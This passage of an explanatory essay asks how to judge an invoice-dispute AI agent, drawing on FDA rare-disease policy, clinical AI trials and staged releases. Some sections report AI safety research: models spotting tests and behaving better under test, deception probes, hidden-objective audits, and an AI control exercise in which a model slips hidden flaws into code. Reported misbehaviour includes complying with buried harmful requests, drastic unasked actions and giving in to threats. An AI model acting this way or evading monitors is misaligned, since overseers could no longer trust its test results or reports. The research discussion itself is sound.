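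In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each action. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and picked the most realistic. The same measure of realism rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which could still identify the real record in 93% of comparisons.

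More realistic tests also produced different failures. Sonnet 4.6 more often complied with harmful requests buried in routine work, while GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps of its own, such as emailing a regulator unasked. But realism also made the opportunities to misbehave less obvious in Petri 2.0, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehaviour after such a change may therefore mean only that the test has become weaker.

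### What a clean result supports

The 1% bound from 300 disputes without a failure applies only to the distribution of disputes that the generator samples, and only if the disputes are independent and the judge misses no errors. If no kind of dispute is more than five times as common in real trade as among the generated disputes, and the agent's error rate on each kind is the same in both, the bound for real trade is 5%. The test gives no bound for kinds of dispute that the generator never produces.

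A single failure can prove more than many clean runs. Kimi K3's 13 runs disprove the claim that it always obeys a written rule against editing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra's 100 clean runs don't prove that claim for Terra, since its true failure rate in such sessions could still be 3%. A failure counts only if the situation could arise in real use and the judge was right to call it a failure, so a clerk should check both. Even then, it shows that the agent can fail in this way, but not how often it will. Anthropic cautions that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of its instructions could provoke the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary.

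The wholesaler should save each confirmed failure and replay it on every later version of the agent. After a fix, the wholesaler should also test the agent on newly generated disputes of the same kind, because the agent may have learned to handle only the one that exposed the fault.

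## Arguing from mechanism when cases are few

To predict how the agent will handle untested kinds of dispute, the wholesaler needs to know why the agent gets other disputes right and whether the same reason will apply to the new ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recently had to decide how far to trust this kind of argument, because some new drugs may have only one patient.

### KJ Muldoon's treatment

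KJ Muldoon, the infant with CPS1 deficiency, was born in the summer of 2024. Only about half of infants with the condition survive early infancy, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies to Treat Rare Diseases*. At five months, KJ was on the liver transplant list.

KJ's treatment consisted of two kinds of RNA packed in tiny fat particles that carry them to the liver. One contains the instructions for a base editor, a protein that changes single letters of DNA. The other, the guide RNA, directs the editor to the faulty letter in his CPS1 gene. The developers first tested the treatment in cells, mice and monkeys. In mice with a version of KJ's disease, it edited 42% of liver cells. Two of the developers, Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas, reported in slides that there were no observable adverse events in monkeys at 1.5 mg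 per kilogram, though some liver enzymes rose temporarily.

The FDA reviewed the application in one week. KJ received a first dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in February 2025 and a second dose of 0.3 mg per kilogram about a month later. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that he could then eat more protein, needed half as much of the medicine that removes excess nitrogen, and got through viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. He had no serious adverse events, but long-term safety and benefit are still unknown.

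### What the FDA asks for

Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, used KJ's case as a model for approving other such treatments. Both were then senior FDA officials. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft guidance published in February, turned their outline into detailed recommendations with five elements:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality has a clear connection to the disease.
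2. The therapy targets that abnormality or something close to it in the chain of causes.
3. Researchers have documented the course of the disease in untreated patients.
4. Tests confirm that the therapy hit its target.
5. Patients improve.

The draft keeps the existing legal standard, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). A company still needs one adequate and well-controlled study, plus confirmatory evidence. But that study may be the first in humans, and it may compare patients with the documented course of the untreated disease instead of a placebo group.

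This comparison is only as reliable as the record of untreated patients. Suppose a share q of them improve as much as the treated patient did. If the therapy either always works or does nothing, one patient's improvement multiplies the odds that it works by 1/q. The odds double if q is one half and rise fiftyfold if q is one in 50. KJ's survival alone would be weak evidence, because about half of infants with the condition survive early infancy anyway. His greater tolerance of protein on less medicine is stronger evidence if few patients improve in that way on their own.

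Doctors also tend to treat patients at their sickest, when many would improve somewhat without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Prasad and Makary want clinical data strong enough to rule it out. That can be hard to get. For example, Li and colleagues describe the efficacy of milasen, an earlier drug made for one patient, as uncertain.

The February guidance and a second one from October 2026, on gene editing, are both still drafts. The FDA took comments on the October draft until 27 November. It has finalized a related guidance on how companies should show that cell and gene therapies are potent (RAPS, *FDA finalizes cell and gene therapy potency guidance*). It has also issued supporting drafts on its safety standards for genome editing and, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), on reusing data from earlier products.

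### From one mutation to the next

Another child with CPS1 deficiency may have a different mutation and need a different guide RNA. The rest of the treatment could stay the same. The October draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), would let a company cover several versions in one application. MichBio's *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, from a trade association, describes how this would work:

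1. The company states in advance which parts of the treatment may vary and by how much. The FDA calls these boundaries the individualized feature space.
2. It tests some versions in patients.
3. For a new mutation within the boundaries, it makes a new version and uses laboratory tests to show that the editor works on it.
4. It checks every new combination of guide RNA and editor for unintended edits, because a new guide may lead the editor to the wrong place.
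5. The FDA treats the new version as a manufacturing change, so the company doesn't need another clinical trial if the existing evidence is good enough.

A company needs the FDA's prior approval to widen the boundaries, and may need a new application for a change that fundamentally alters the product. The versions tested in patients should also represent the full range the company wants to cover, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026). Beam Therapeutics is developing three editors for different mutations that cause the metabolic disease phenylketonuria. It expects a new version to need about 10% of a full development package, but no company has yet tested that estimate.

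So the FDA would be judging a process for making treatments as well as each treatment. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a company may also use checks on one product's manufacturing to support a similar product made by the same process at the same site.

The argument depends on a laboratory result that predicts what will happen in patients. KJ's developers bred mice carrying short stretches of human DNA around four mutations, two in CPS1 and two in the gene behind phenylketonuria, to test editors for different mutations in the same kind of animal. But if every editor that helped patients had edited at least 40% of cells in such mice, those successes would not show whether 20% is enough. MichBio points out that the draft does not itself establish that laboratory findings predict patients' outcomes.

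A few successes justify little confidence without knowledge of the mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a record of similar products would give the next version an 80% chance of success after three successful ones. Any further confidence has to come from what the versions share, and gene editors share a good deal that a laboratory can measure.

### Therapies that should have worked

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, who study medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, support the framework for treatments like KJ's. But they warn in their comment to the FDA (Penn LDI, *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework*, 2026) that it could be used too widely. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to explain why a randomised trial is infeasible and to document that the mutation is unique to the patient. Yet FDA leaders have said publicly that the framework could also apply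 to common diseases, for which trials are usually possible.

This has happened before with accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 to get drugs to people dying of AIDS. The FDA dismissed concerns that it would become the norm, but nearly a third of cancer drugs now get approval this way, the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society notes, and many of them have not been shown to extend life.

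Fernandez Lynch gives the example of four drugs from the company Sarepta for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. All four had a plausible mechanism, but none has shown a clinical benefit in trials, and a recent trial of two of them found little difference from placebo. Three of the four help muscle cells make a shortened form of dystrophin, a protein that patients lack, but in amounts too small to help them.

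A plausible mechanism can also hide harm. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in full in 1991, two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, so only a trial that counted deaths could reveal the harm.

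Follow-up after approval is therefore important. Under the February draft, companies are expected to keep collecting data on safety, and on efficacy if it might fade. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also want changes to the post-approval requirements. Arnold & Porter notes that the draft gives no details of how companies would collect the safety data.

Some patient organizations have nearly the opposite worry. The Muscular Dystrophy Association, in comments reported on the Friends of Cancer Research website, said that for most of the ultra-rare groups who might benefit, the course of the untreated disease may not be well documented. A strict reading of the framework would then exclude them. Ropes & Gray adds that the FDA recently turned down several rare-disease therapies that relied on similar evidence, so companies can't be sure the agency will apply its draft as written.

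Supporters answer that the framework is safe if the FDA keeps it narrow. Timothy Yu and colleagues, including KJ's developers, would reserve it for treatments backed by compelling genetic evidence, such as those that correct a mutation back to the normal sequence. They would also require companies to send their results to a shared database, so that each patient's outcome could inform the next treatment. *Do the math* argues more generally that biological understanding counts as evidence and must carry more weight as patient groups shrink. But it distinguishes a plausible mechanism, which makes sense as an explanation, from a causal one, where evidence supports the claim that the treatment produced the outcome.

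The two sides largely agree about KJ. They disagree about diseases in which more steps lie between the target and the patient's health, and the failures above are good reasons for caution there. The argument for correcting a gene that a patient needs has far fewer steps than the argument for suppressing a symptom that happens to predict death.

### What would play each part for an agent

Suppose the agent sometimes pays invoices it should refuse because the supplier makes a threat, and its developer retrains it to stop.

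| Element | KJ's treatment | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause | A faulty letter in the CPS1 gene | The reason the agent gives in to threats |
| Therapy aimed at the cause | A base editor with a matching guide RNA | Training meant to change that reason |
| Untreated course | Records of other infants with the disease | The same model without the new training |
| Proof that the target was hit | Edited liver cells in mice | Evidence that the reason changed, as well as the test scores |
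| Improvement | More protein and less medicine | Fewer wrong payments, including under kinds of threat absent from the training |

It is easier to establish how the agent would have behaved without the training. The developer can replay the same disputes hundreds of times with the models from before and after the training, while KJ's doctors had one patient and could not see how he would have done untreated.

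Finding the cause is much harder. The agent may give in because its earlier training rewarded it for pleasing people, because it overestimates the cost of a missed delivery, or because it copies a pattern from business letters in its training data. All three explanations are plausible, and each predicts different failures. If the first is correct, for example, the agent may also give in to a polite supplier who makes no threat.

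A plausible explanation of good behaviour can be wrong. Mythos 5's answers in the AISI replays suggested that it had identified the attack as harmful, but it went ahead anyway.

### Whether training carries over

The mechanism argument depends on training changing behaviour in situations unlike the training cases. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas that it faced itself. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

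They also trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, which improved its test scores but not its results on separate audits. A wholesaler that saw only the test scores might have chosen this training and expected it to work on new disputes.

These results suggest that the advice training changed something general, though they do not show what, while the test-like training mainly taught the model how to behave in situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues inferred from behaviour on other tests that the effects of training carried over, so the evidence is strongest for situations resembling those tests. It also comes from older models, and applying it to a new one assumes that the same training will work the same way.

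Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over and some doesn't. But given Lindsey's assessment, a developer should test whether training carries over before relying on it.

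The developer could train the invoice agent on some kinds of pressure and test it on others. It might train on threats of legal action and bad publicity, leave out every threat to stop deliveries, and then see whether the agent still gives in to one before Easter. If it does, the training has probably not fixed the cause. If it doesn't, the developer has some reason to expect the agent to resist a threat nobody has thought of, though the test covers only a few kinds of threat and each counts as roughly one case.

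### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, as well as how the model behaves, so it could supply the missing proof that training achieved its aim. A common tool is the probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model to estimate whether a condition holds, such as the model being deceptive.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes for the open model Llama 3.3 70B on simple examples, including answers the model gave when told to be honest or to deceive. They then tried the probes in more realistic situations, such as one in which the model hid insider trading. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

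A probe can add evidence about a single decision, which an average error rate cannot do. Suppose that in disputes like the olive-oil one, the agent has a 10% chance of paying because of the threat. A probe catches 95% of such payments and wrongly flags 1% of other decisions. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the threat drove the decision falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%.

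But the 95% is an average over the cases used to test the probe. If the probe catches half of such payments in unfamiliar disputes, the chance falls only to about 5%. The wholesaler has moved the question about new cases from the agent to the probe. That can still help, because the agent and the probe may fail on different disputes.

Anthropic used interpretability to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Researchers found patterns inside the model linked to recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Ordinary test scores could not have shown this. But the assessment gives no error rate, because nobody had a list of the model's real faults to check the findings against.

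Researchers can measure error rates by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Only the three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. Three successes in three attempts mean that the true failure rate for such teams could still be as high as 63%, by the same zero-failure formula as before. The successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

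The wholesaler could do little of this itself, since companies that sell access to their models rarely let customers examine the models' internals. It would have to rely on the developer's findings, which probably won't be about invoices.

### How well anyone understands the cause

The gene-editing analogy is most useful for the idea of stating in advance what may vary. The wholesaler could fix the agent's model, instructions and tools, treat any new model as a new product, and let suppliers, amounts and goods vary within the range it has tested. That range would include a new olive oil supplier but not a first contract under foreign law, so the agent would refer disputes under foreign law until someone had tested it on them.

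The analogy is weakest in how well the cause is understood. KJ's doctors knew which DNA letter was wrong, why it mattered and what the correct letter was, and a laboratory could check edited cells for the change. Training a language model adjusts a vast number of internal values at once, and nobody can yet list the ones that make it give in to a threat. A probe shows that some pattern accompanies a behaviour, and suppressing the pattern can show that it contributes, but other causes may remain. Suppliers may also change their threats once the old ones stop working, whereas a mutation does not adapt to the gene editor.

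For these reasons, evidence about an agent's mechanism should add to testing instead of replacing it. Conservative Bayesian inference can combine the two. Suppose the wholesaler wants to show that the agent makes serious errors in fewer than 1 in 100 disputes, with a goal of 1 in 1,000. If the wholesaler is 50% confident beforehand that the agent meets the goal, it needs 326 disputes without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. If good evidence about the agent's training raises that prior confidence to 70%, it needs 232. The reduction of 94 disputes is useful, but the wholesaler sees that many in less than two weeks.

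Mechanism-based evidence is much stronger for the ordinary software around the model. An engineer can read the short piece of code that enforces the £5,000 cap, see why it works, and check that the agent has no other way to pay. The cap should therefore hold even in kinds of dispute no one has imagined.

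## Trying the whole system and releasing it in stages

A randomised trial can show how the agent's decisions affect real trade. Replays and generated disputes can't, because they don't reproduce how a real supplier would react. Although no dispute repeats, the wholesaler can randomly assign each supplier to the agent or to clerks. If suppliers assigned to the agent stop delivering at a higher rate than the rest, by more than chance would explain, the decision rule is causing the wholesaler to lose suppliers.

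### Randomising suppliers or clinicians

A cluster trial assigns whole groups to one treatment or the other. The wholesaler should randomise suppliers, not single disputes, because a supplier who gets a generous payment from the agent may push harder in its next dispute, whoever handles it. Randomising by supplier makes the trial less precise. With 200 suppliers, 15 disputes each a year, and the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so a year's 3,000 disputes give about as much information as 790 independent ones. That is just about enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of disputes that end with a missed delivery.

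Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a cluster trial of a language model at 16 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see the patients there. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The trial worked like this:

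1. A statistician randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same records system without it.
2. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients, who did not know which group their officer was in.
3. Research assistants, who did not know either, phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later.
4. Physicians judged whether the treatment had failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the officer had missed a diagnosis. They worked from summaries that did not mention the officer's group.

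Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). That corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. Randomising only 103 people can easily leave such imbalances. The adjustment was part of the main analysis, but an estimate that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of benefit.

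The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, since its designers had sized it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. But detecting a modest difference in such events would have taken more than 100,000 patients, so the trial doesn't rule out rare harms.

The tool did improve the officers' records, with reviewers more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate (odds ratio 1.74). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors need not produce measurably better outcomes, because about 98% of patients did well within two weeks even without the tool, and many errors in the notes may do no harm in that time. Similarly, clerks might find fewer errors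 in the agent's files while the wholesaler loses just as many suppliers.

### What an average benefit leaves open

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, examined an infant with the tool's help. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it on any other day. She may be right, but nobody can observe how the same visit would have gone without the tool.

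The trial's average can't show how many patients the tool helped or harmed either. Suppose treatment would fail for 20 in 1,000 patients without the tool and 15 in 1,000 with it. Then

patients helped − patients harmed = 5 per 1,000.

The tool may have prevented five failures and caused none, or prevented all 20 and caused 15 new ones in other patients. Both possibilities give the same counts, and a larger trial would not distinguish them, because each patient's outcome can be observed with the tool or without it, but not both.

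Subgroup results can narrow the range. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect varied with age, sex or time of visit, but with 196 failures in total, they could have detected only large differences.

### Randomising moments

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person many times, at each moment when the system could act. Klasnja and colleagues used this design in 2019 to test HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to move, with 44 adults over six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or didn't, giving up to 210 randomisations per person. The researchers counted the person's steps in the 30 minutes after each randomisation.

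On average, a suggestion raised the step count by 14%, or 35 steps (p = 0.06). The increase was 66% at the start of the study and faded over the following weeks. A simple comparison of people with and without the app might have missed this decline.

The design resembles a set of n-of-1 trials analysed together, but the situation can differ each time, so it suits decisions that never repeat exactly. Whenever the agent makes a deduction, the wholesaler could have it choose at random whether to send the supplier a short explanation, and record whether the supplier accepts the deduction within a week.

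The outcome has to appear before the next randomisation, or the effects of the two options will be hard to separate. The trial also can't show whether the agent drives suppliers away over a year, because every supplier experiences both options. The wholesaler needs the cluster trial to answer that question.

### Widening use in steps

A trial can expose half the suppliers to a bad agent from the first day. Staged release starts with closer supervision and relaxes it as results come in. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, gives the company's account of the stages:

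| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. For the final stage, Lund reports a 10% sample each month, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a sample.

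If the physicians found no errors at all, the zero-failure bound on the error rate would be 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. But a 95% agreement target allows five disagreements in 100 prescriptions, so meeting it supports a much weaker claim. Legion, another company in Utah's programme, has stricter targets for its prescription-renewal AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

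| Target | Most disagreements allowed | 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of 100 | 5 | 10% |
| More than 98% of 250 | 4 | 3.6% |
| More than 99% of 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% |

Physicians disagree with one another, so a physician's disagreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is wrong. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with each other. If physicians agree with the AI much more often than with each other, the AI may be very good, or the physicians may be approving whatever it proposes. The wholesaler can avoid this ambiguity in its first stage by having clerks decide each dispute before they see the agent's answer.

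Once the agent works alone, a sample catches errors slowly. Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of disputes and a clerk checks 20 a week, about a third of the total. The chance of catching at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% in one week, and 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91% in 12 weeks.

The first catch takes five and a half weeks on average, by which time the agent has made about three errors. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much harm three errors would do. A stage should also last long enough for mistakes to surface. If suppliers take two months to complain about a wrongful refusal, four weeks without complaints are little evidence that the agent's refusals are correct.

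The wholesaler can combine staged release with a trial by drawing lots for the order in which its depots get the agent. Trial statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design. Each month, the wholesaler can compare the depots that have the agent with those still waiting. The analysis must allow for changes over time, because more depots have the agent by Easter than in January.

### Checking the results every week

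A manager who checks the results every week will be tempted to widen the agent's powers in the first good week. An ordinary significance test is valid only if the results are checked once, at a time fixed in advance. Testing at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%.

Some tests stay valid however often people look at them. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. To show that the agent's error rate is below 1%, the wholesaler audits disputes at random and updates the score after each:

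- After a correct decision, multiply by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- After an error, multiply by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

These factors compare how well error rates of 0.1% and 1% predict each result. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the rate is higher, the game is unfavourable. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The wholesaler can therefore check the score daily and accept the claim, at 95% confidence, as soon as it reaches 20.

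This test requires 332 audits without an error, compared with 299 for a test that checks the results only once. Each error adds about 254 correct decisions to the requirement, but the wholesaler doesn't have to start again.

The same method can serve as an alarm. An error now multiplies the score by 5 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.96, which compares a 5% error rate with a 1% rate. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20, and three errors in the first 47 audits are enough to bring it there. If the agent's error rate is no higher than 1%, the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding. If the rate is 5%, the alarm sounds after about 90 audits on average, or four to five weeks at 20 audits a week.

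Both scores depend on the clerks recognising errors during audits. They also average over disputes, so the agent can fail in a rare setting without triggering an alarm.

### A good average and a closed road

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the best safety records of any system that acts alone. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles.

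The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

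Both findings can be correct. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and the cars' injury rate on those miles is 100 times the human average. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, their overall rate as a share of the human rate is

0.9999 × 18% + 0.0001 × 10,000% ≈ 19%.

The headline figure would fall only from 82% to 81%. An incursion that hurts nobody isn't an injury crash, so the cars could enter closures every week without changing the figure.

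California responded by undoing one stage of the release. It barred the cars from freeways, the one setting where they had failed, and let them keep running on city streets. Waymo halted freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026 and also paused them in its other markets, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A wholesaler can pull back in the same way only if it can switch off the agent for one kind of dispute at a time, so it should build that switch before release.

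### What restarts the process

The evidence from each stage applies only to the decision rule and the cases that produced it. Agweyu and colleagues say their results are specific to the model version they tested, a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the trial was published, and these might do better, but the trial can't show that they do.

Not every change requires a complete restart. In another Utah pilot, which renews prescriptions, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The system therefore can't renew antidepressants unsupervised just because it has done well with blood pressure tablets. For the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the methods and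 safety protocols in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment.

The wholesaler could use rules like these:

| Change | What the wholesaler repeats |
|---|---|
| New model version | Saved failures and last quarter's disputes in replay, then clerks' approval of the next 100 decisions |
| New tool, such as the power to cancel orders | Approval of every use of that tool, while other work continues as before |
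| New users, such as suppliers in another country | Approval of decisions for those suppliers only |
| New instructions | Replays, then approval of the kinds of dispute that the instructions affect |

A model change deserves the most caution because it can alter every kind of decision at once. The wholesaler can approve 100 decisions in less than two weeks, so repeating this check is practical even with several updates a year. It should also ask its provider to keep the model version fixed, since it can't repeat the checks after a change it doesn't know about.

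Changes in how users behave are easier to miss. Suppliers may start telling one another which excuses work while the agent and its tools stay the same. This change has no clear start date, so the wholesaler has to rely on the weekly audits to detect it.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

Staged release assumes that people can learn from an early mistake and correct the system before the losses become serious. Paul Christiano made this assumption explicit in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Developers can then keep checking the system's decisions and training it on the results. It will make mistakes on new kinds of case, but the total harm stays small.

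For the invoice agent, the expected harm before a correction is roughly

errors per week × weeks until someone notices and acts × loss per error.

At 0.6 errors a week for six weeks and £500 an error, this comes to about £1,800. The wholesaler can lower any of the three numbers. But if a single error could bankrupt the firm, faster auditing doesn't help, because the first error could do the damage. Christiano calls such settings high-stakes. Good average performance isn't enough in them, and developers need a way to find or prevent the rare disastrous decision before it happens.

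The same agent can face both kinds of setting. A £200 overpayment is low-stakes, but if the agent refuses the olive-oil invoice, the wholesaler might lose its only supplier before Easter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the high-stakes case to its limit. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try". The argument runs as follows:

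1. At some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone, so nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
2. Developers can therefore test safely only below that level, or in conditions where the AI can't do such damage.
3. The first real opportunity differs from every test in ways that matter. The AI is more capable, and it can succeed in acting against people.
4. Good behaviour in the tests may therefore not carry over.

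This is the problem of the unprecedented case with the largest possible loss. Evaluation awareness makes the third step more plausible.

In his reply, *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that the first critical attempt has to succeed but denies that earlier experiments teach little about it. He argues that researchers can study deception and attempts to evade control in weaker systems, try out remedies and learn from the failures. On this view, the critical attempt is one more step in a long series, and the earlier steps help more when that step is small. If capability grows gradually, the last system tested safely will closely resemble the first dangerous one.

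Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that careful preparation often fails when engineers can't fix problems later. They compare the problem to launching space probes, which engineers test thoroughly on the ground but still sometimes lose after launch.

Another reply is to make fewer decisions critical. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assume that a model may be working against its developers and ask whether the safeguards would still work. They had one team design safeguards for a model that writes code, while another team made the model try to slip in hidden flaws. People can repeat this exercise as often as they like because the attacks do no real damage. However, safeguards that stop today's attacks may not stop those of a much more capable model.

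The approaches in these replies are meant to make the first critical attempt resemble what came before it, or to limit what depends on it, but none of them eliminates it. I think the dispute depends on how far results carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones. That is an empirical question, and the evidence on alignment training so far is mixed.

Doctors sometimes begin an irreversible treatment with a smaller dose. KJ's doctors could not reverse an edit to his DNA, so they began with a third of the later dose and waited about a month before giving the larger one. This protects against harms that grow with the dose and show up quickly. It would not have protected him against a rare unintended edit that causes cancer years later.

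### Limit the action, add a decision-maker, or keep the decision

When an error would be hard to undo, the wholesaler can restrict what the agent may do. Nolla's AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company's clinicians handle other medicines. The wholesaler's agent could pay the undisputed part of an invoice at once and leave the rest open. It could also hold each payment for 48 hours so that a clerk who notices a mistake can cancel it, though the delay is a drawback when a supplier wants the money immediately.

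Requiring a second decision-maker can help a good deal if the two make different mistakes. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of invoices and a clerk catches 90% of those errors, 0.1% of invoices are still wrongly paid. If the agent's explanations are so persuasive that the clerk catches only half of the errors, that rises to 0.5%. A second copy of the same model may catch even fewer, as Anthropic's lenient shop manager suggests.

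People also reject good advice. In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 72%. The wholesaler should therefore measure how well the agent and the clerk work together. It could add invoices with known errors to the clerk's queue and count how many the clerk stops.

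The remaining option is to leave the decision to people. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the state's prescription-renewal pilot because, it argued, each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment that only licensed practitioners should make. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the company must show safety in the first phase before the second begins. This addresses average safety better than it addresses the board's claim about each patient. A patient on an outdated drug may come to harm slowly, long after the early renewals have passed review.

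A rough calculation shows where the wholesaler should keep a decision. Suppose the agent saves £15 of a clerk's time on each dispute. Delegating pays only if the extra risk of an error, multiplied by its cost, is below £15:

| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable extra error rate | Clean disputes needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| £1,500 | 1% | 299 |
| £15,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| £50,000 | 0.03% | about 10,000 |

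The last column assumes the clerk never makes mistakes, so it overstates the evidence needed. But if losing the olive-oil supplier before Easter would cost £50,000, the wholesaler would need more than three years of disputes like this one to justify saving a quarter of an hour, so it should give this dispute to a clerk.
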